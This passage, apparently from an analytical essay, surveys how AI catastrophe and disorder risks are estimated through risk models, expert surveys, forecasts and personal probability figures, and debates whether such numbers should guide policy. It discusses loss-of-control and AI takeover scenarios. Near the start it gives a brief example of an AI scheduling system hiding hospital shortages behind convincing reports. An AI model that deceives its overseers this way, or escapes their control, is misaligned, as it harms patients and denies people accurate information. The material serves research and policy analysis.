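Assessors examine how the aspects could combine to cause harm. They trace consequences forwards from the system to society, and backwards from a harm to what would make it possible. High and low ability can both be dangerous. For example, a system that schedules hospital deliveries might cause shortages because it plans badly, or hide them because it is good at producing convincing reports. This systematic approach is meant to keep assessors from examining only the dangers that are already widely discussed.

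The assessors then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and record their assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level matrix with harms from marginal to globally catastrophic. For likelihood, the suggested formula multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm.

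Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty, but multiplying them widens the range quickly. If each of the three probabilities is between 1% and 10%, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Broad bands can still separate a remote danger from a pressing one, but they are much less useful for deciding whether superintelligence *would probably* cause disorder. If each band is ten times the one below, the top band runs from 10% to 100%, so it covers both "unlikely" and "almost certain".

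### Putting a price on anxiety

Analysts need a common unit to compare the severity of a blackout, a disease and a wave of fear, and they usually choose money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses economic impact as a proxy for severity when comparing 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It separates mild "deviations" from "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging but possible to contain, and from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. It doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

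One of their assumptions shows how an analyst can price a social harm. It supposes that 2.74 million more people develop anxiety disorders, at a cost of $2,305 each:

2,740,000 × $2,305 ≈ $6.3 billion

The method is simple, and anyone can change the inputs. But the result is close to the estimated $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies. Few people would consider that outage almost as bad as nearly three million people developing an anxiety disorder.

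A cost per case usually counts things with a price, such as treatment and lost work, and leaves out most of the suffering. It may make the harm look smaller where people can't get treatment, because they spend less. Analysts can include the suffering by asking how much people would pay to avoid it. If the answer were a hypothetical $10,000 per person, the total would be $27 billion. However, people's answers depend heavily on how much money they have.

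For general disorder, the more serious omission is the effect of anxiety on everyone's ability to cope. Multiplying the number of frightened people by $2,305 gives the same $6.3 billion wherever they live. But three million of them scattered across a continent would mainly need treatment, while the same number in one city, including many nurses and police officers who stopped going to work, could weaken the city's response to every other problem.

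### Harms that don't start with an event

The published methods leave out much of the argument for disorder. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time through cascading effects, such as labour-market disruption. Jackson and colleagues exclude labour displacement and concentrate on attackers who use AI for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on parts of the loss-of-control risk. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain.

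These limits have good technical reasons. Multiplying frequency, probability and harm requires countable events, such as attempted attacks. A gradual fall in hiring has no such starting event, and the steps from it to unrest don't form a clear sequence. SaferAI's networks also can't represent feedback between unrest and weak government, because they cover a single year and can't contain causal loops.

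Wisakanto and colleagues aim for wider coverage by explicitly including indirect harms that grow and spread through connected social systems. An assessor could use their framework to consider unemployment or a loss of trust in government, but would have to choose the band almost entirely by judgement.

The most detailed estimates cover attacks and, to a lesser extent, uncontrolled AI systems. No comparable estimates exist for weakened government, unemployment or the spread of harm between sectors. A government that relied only on the available estimates could spend heavily on cyber defence and neglect unemployment because attacks are easier to count. It could begin to correct this with simulations that include feedback, using past recessions and blackouts to set the starting values, but the simulations would also need testing.

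### Experts and scarce data

When there are few records, analysts ask experts. Murray and colleagues use a procedure in which experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers, which the analysts combine. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

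Experts can need up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and few people know enough about both AI and the danger being assessed. SaferAI therefore also experimented with having language models answer as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds. Uplift estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Five specialists simulated by one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In one comparison, the simulated experts closely matched only one of two groups of human experts.

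Murray and colleagues also tested a human reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can recognise a bad estimate about familiar cyber attacks. It is weak evidence that specialists could do the same for superintelligence, because nobody has experience of it to compare an estimate with.

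Experts on AI risk may also share a bias. Carlsmith notes that he talks about the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, and that he and they are much more likely than other people to be worried about it. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but says it is difficult. Critics can have the opposite bias for the same reason.

The absence of disasters is informative, but less than people tend to think. If a type of attack hasn't happened in 30 years, an annual probability of 10% is hard to believe, because there would be only a 4% chance of going that long without one. But an annual probability of 2% would be compatible with the record. General disorder caused by AI hasn't happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. By the same reasoning, and with no other information, those four years rule out only an annual probability above about 53%. There is no such record for superintelligence.

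### Checking the estimates

Even the nuclear industry has found it hard to check its risk estimates. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation added up across reactors). In 1978 expert reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and a year later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone damaged five cores. The comparison is rough because the study covered only two American designs, but it suggests that the real risk was several times the estimate.

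The study was still useful because it drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which were later central to the accident at Three Mile Island. A risk model can therefore be right about weak points even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong, and this may also be true of risk models for AI. In the hospital example above, fuel supplies deserve attention whatever the exact probabilities are.

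AI systems will change before analysts have decades of operation to learn from. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Contributors to the Jackson paper include developers of the SaferAI and Wisakanto methods. They have reason to be hopeful about the field, which makes their account of its gaps more persuasive.

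Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before uplift trials and comparing them with the results. They also want to check predictions against security companies' records of real attacks. If a risk model predicted ten times as much damage and the annual figures showed no change, that would be strong evidence against it. A match would be harder to interpret because AI models, attackers and defences all change at the same time. A rise in attacks after the release of a new AI model wouldn't prove that the AI model caused it.

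The same approach could work for some of the neglected social pathways. Before a large employer or a benefits agency replaced staff with AI, forecasters could publish estimates of how many people would lose income, how long they would take to recover it, and how many complaints, strikes or protests would follow. Such replacements happen often enough to test forecasts several times a year. If forecasters did badly on these tests, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about a whole society.

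## How strongly essays, surveys and formal analyses state their conclusions

Many writers on AI have drawn conclusions about a whole society, or all of humanity, without waiting for such tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is among the most confident. MIRI's *The Problem* states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

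Hammond's thesis for the Foundation for American Innovation is closer to general disorder. He argues that "state collapse / regime change" is likely even in the best cases. Amodei is much more careful in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says he isn't claiming "certainty or even likelihood". Newport is about as sure as MIRI but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the leading laboratories can't build superintelligence.

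Official and academic documents mostly make more limited claims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and SaferAI's models cover only particular kinds of cyber attack.

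| Text | Outcome claimed | Certainty | Conditions | Date | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Human extinction | "Expected"; above 90% | Current methods; for the 90%, no aggressive policy response soon | Superhuman AI possibly within a year or two, probably within two decades | A halt to development, or far better methods |
| Hammond | State collapse or regime change | Likely, even in the best cases | An intelligence explosion | None | Deep reforms would help government adapt |
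| Amodei | AI takeover, destructive misuse, seizure of power, economic and other upheaval | Possible; "odds are good" if people act carefully | Powerful AI arrives | Powerful AI possibly within one to two years of January 2026 | Stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger action |
| Newport | No superintelligence from today's laboratories; some "cyber mayhem" | Near certain about the first | For the mayhem, laboratories carry on as now | None | Not stated |
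| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunctions and systemic harm | Some harm documented, the rest uncertain | Pace of progress and quality of risk management | Slower, steady or much faster progress all plausible to 2030 | New evidence, which emerges slowly |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment | Possible; no probability | Safeguards and recovery both fail | None | Measurements of detection, intervention and recovery |
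| SaferAI | Damage from specified cyber attacks | A range with a stated confidence | A given level of AI skill | About 12 months | Records of real attacks |

Only Hammond predicts anything like general disorder. Amodei raises it as a question, when he asks whether very fast change could be "radically destabilizing".

MIRI and Hammond both name actions that would change the outcome. Naming an observation that should change the forecast would help readers more, because they could use it to catch a mistake. Amodei comes closer to doing this. In January he wanted limited rules and wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he called for the whole industry to slow down.

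Strong language about the stakes can make a modest claim about likelihood easy to miss. Amodei imagines a security official describing such AI as possibly the most serious national security threat ever, but he denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He calls its probability "measurable" but doesn't give a figure.

An author's certainty also doesn't determine what the author wants done. Newport is doubtful about superintelligence but still wants outsiders to intervene, because he considers OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments reckless.

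### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

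AI Impacts ran the next survey round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the same general question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. The share of those invited who would put the risk at 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, to about 95%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody can tell from the survey alone where the true share lies between them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now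 publish less.

A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question before the event began.

The wording of the questions also affects the forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing and selection effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace, who led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people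 underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), examined the reasons for these disagreements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, asking how far they agreed with nine statements, and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent because a danger can be real but exaggerated.

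Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts regard AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried people also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to look for them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

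Interviews give more detail than surveys but cover fewer people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. The most common worries were concentrated power and fast progress out of public view, neither of which would necessarily disrupt public order.

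*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI. This is a policy preference, which a person could hold because they see a 5% chance of extinction or a 50% chance of riots.

None of these questions is about a lasting breakdown of government or essential services. A researcher who was almost certain that such a breakdown would happen, but expected humanity to recover, could honestly answer "1%" to the AI Impacts question.

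### Forecasts of specified events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defines outcomes more precisely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

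A second question concerned a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Experts answered for two possible worlds:

| AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to superintelligence, so this is probably the closest that any of these surveys comes to covering the effects of superintelligence. But neither threshold fits general disorder. The lower one is so low that the short 2003 blackout, with its roughly 90 extra deaths, would have passed it if AI had been the cause. The upper one, more than 800 million deaths, is so high that general disorder could fall far short of it, for example if most of Europe lost reliable power, courts and payments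 for two years and ten million people died. The panel's answers therefore put only very loose limits on the probability of disorder.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the institute's survey sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would mostly be a forecast of despotism rather than general disorder.

Even when a question is precise, a summary can misstate the answers. Experts on the same panel had earlier predicted what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI progress most resembled a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after criticism. The two differ because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid"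 would also be sure that most of the panel wouldn't.

### Personal estimates

In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, which is a personal judgement. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes the estimate slightly, attributing it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and applying it to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. The earlier deadline resembles Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

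Other researchers' figures range widely. Field cites 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes Nanda's and Irving's figures from interviews by Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%", but only if there is a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots.

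Some experts avoid giving a number for the risk, or doubt the number they give. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

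MIRI quotes two other figures from Hinton. He would give 10% over 20 years if he were advising governments, but in April 2024 he said he "actually" thinks the risk is more than 50%. The same expert can evidently give quite different numbers for different purposes.

### Why the strength differs

How strongly a text states its conclusions depends a good deal on its purpose. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which makes no specific policy recommendations. Speaking for himself, he has compared the current path to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". The report's contributors include Kasirzadeh, who describes how AI could lead to collapse, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly. When people with such different views write and review a text together, they tend to settle on claims that most of them can accept. MIRI, by contrast, writes to persuade governments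 to act quickly and can argue for a single conclusion.

A cautiously worded conclusion need not imply that governments should wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench useless measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

A broader outcome is also easier to predict confidently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion had a 60% chance of changing a country's regime while the state kept working, and a 5% chance of destroying the state. "State collapse / regime change" would then be 65% likely, though collapse alone would be only 5% likely. Hammond's thesis could therefore be true and still give little support to a prediction of disorder. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that people on both sides of the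 debate similarly use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as though they meant the same thing.

Two forecasts can look far apart because one has no stated conditions. MIRI's 90% assumes no aggressive policy response, while Hubinger's figure has no stated condition. Someone who accepted MIRI's 90%, but saw only a one-in-nine chance that people would build superintelligence by current methods without such a response, would put extinction by that route at 10%, which matches Hubinger's overall estimate.

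Formal models usually reach narrower conclusions because they cover only what can be modelled. Their results also depend on how the modeller summarises uncertainty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and argues that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He warns that averages mislead when plausible values differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

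Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 20%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is about 7%, which, as Bates points out, matches none of the three possibilities. A government that doesn't know which one it faces still has about a 7% chance of catastrophe, so the average is usually the better number for deciding on precautions.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of AI existential risk. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count similar past events, such as car accidents. An astronomer can combine physical theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement.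 They argue that estimates for extinction by AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers", because there are no similar events and no such theory to base them on.

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with financial incentives, but few changed their minds.

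A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster's probability for a rare event is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still give a 1% probability to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

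They also object on democratic grounds that a state restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess doesn't qualify. With billions of lives at stake, even a guess of a 1% risk could seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They would rather governments relied on forecasts of nearer, clearer events and chose policies that help against a range of possible risks.

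A reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from MIRI, but it doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

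*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical probabilities because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Two days before that rise, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a good argument for using numbers to forecast wars, but forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from, and everyone soon found out who was right.

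The same essay describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the estimate for catastrophe to one in a thousand. That increase is too large, because by Bayes' rule, observing an event that had a 1% probability can multiply an earlier estimate by at most 100. The sceptic's estimate could therefore rise to one in ten thousand at most. Readers can find this mistake only because the essay gives numbers, which lends some support to its argument.

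Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against estimates of the probability that superintelligence would bring down a whole society than against forecasts of how long a hospital or bank would take to recover from an attack.

### What confidence is worth

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued that it was too cold to launch. When managers asked them to quantify the danger, they couldn't. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

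A confident warning can therefore be right even without a calculation. The engineers also had specific evidence from an earlier cold launch, when hot gas had damaged the rockets' rubber seals. MIRI's confidence is likewise no reason to accept or reject its argument, which depends on whether its premises about how AI systems acquire goals are true.

A formal model can also give a low figure because it leaves out much of the risk. If a model correctly finds a 1% risk of disorder from cyber attacks, the total risk is at least 1%, but the model sets no upper limit because it leaves out weakened government, unemployment and every other cause. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the extreme example of fitting a trend to the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably produce a minute chance of extinction, but only because the trend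 would describe current AI.
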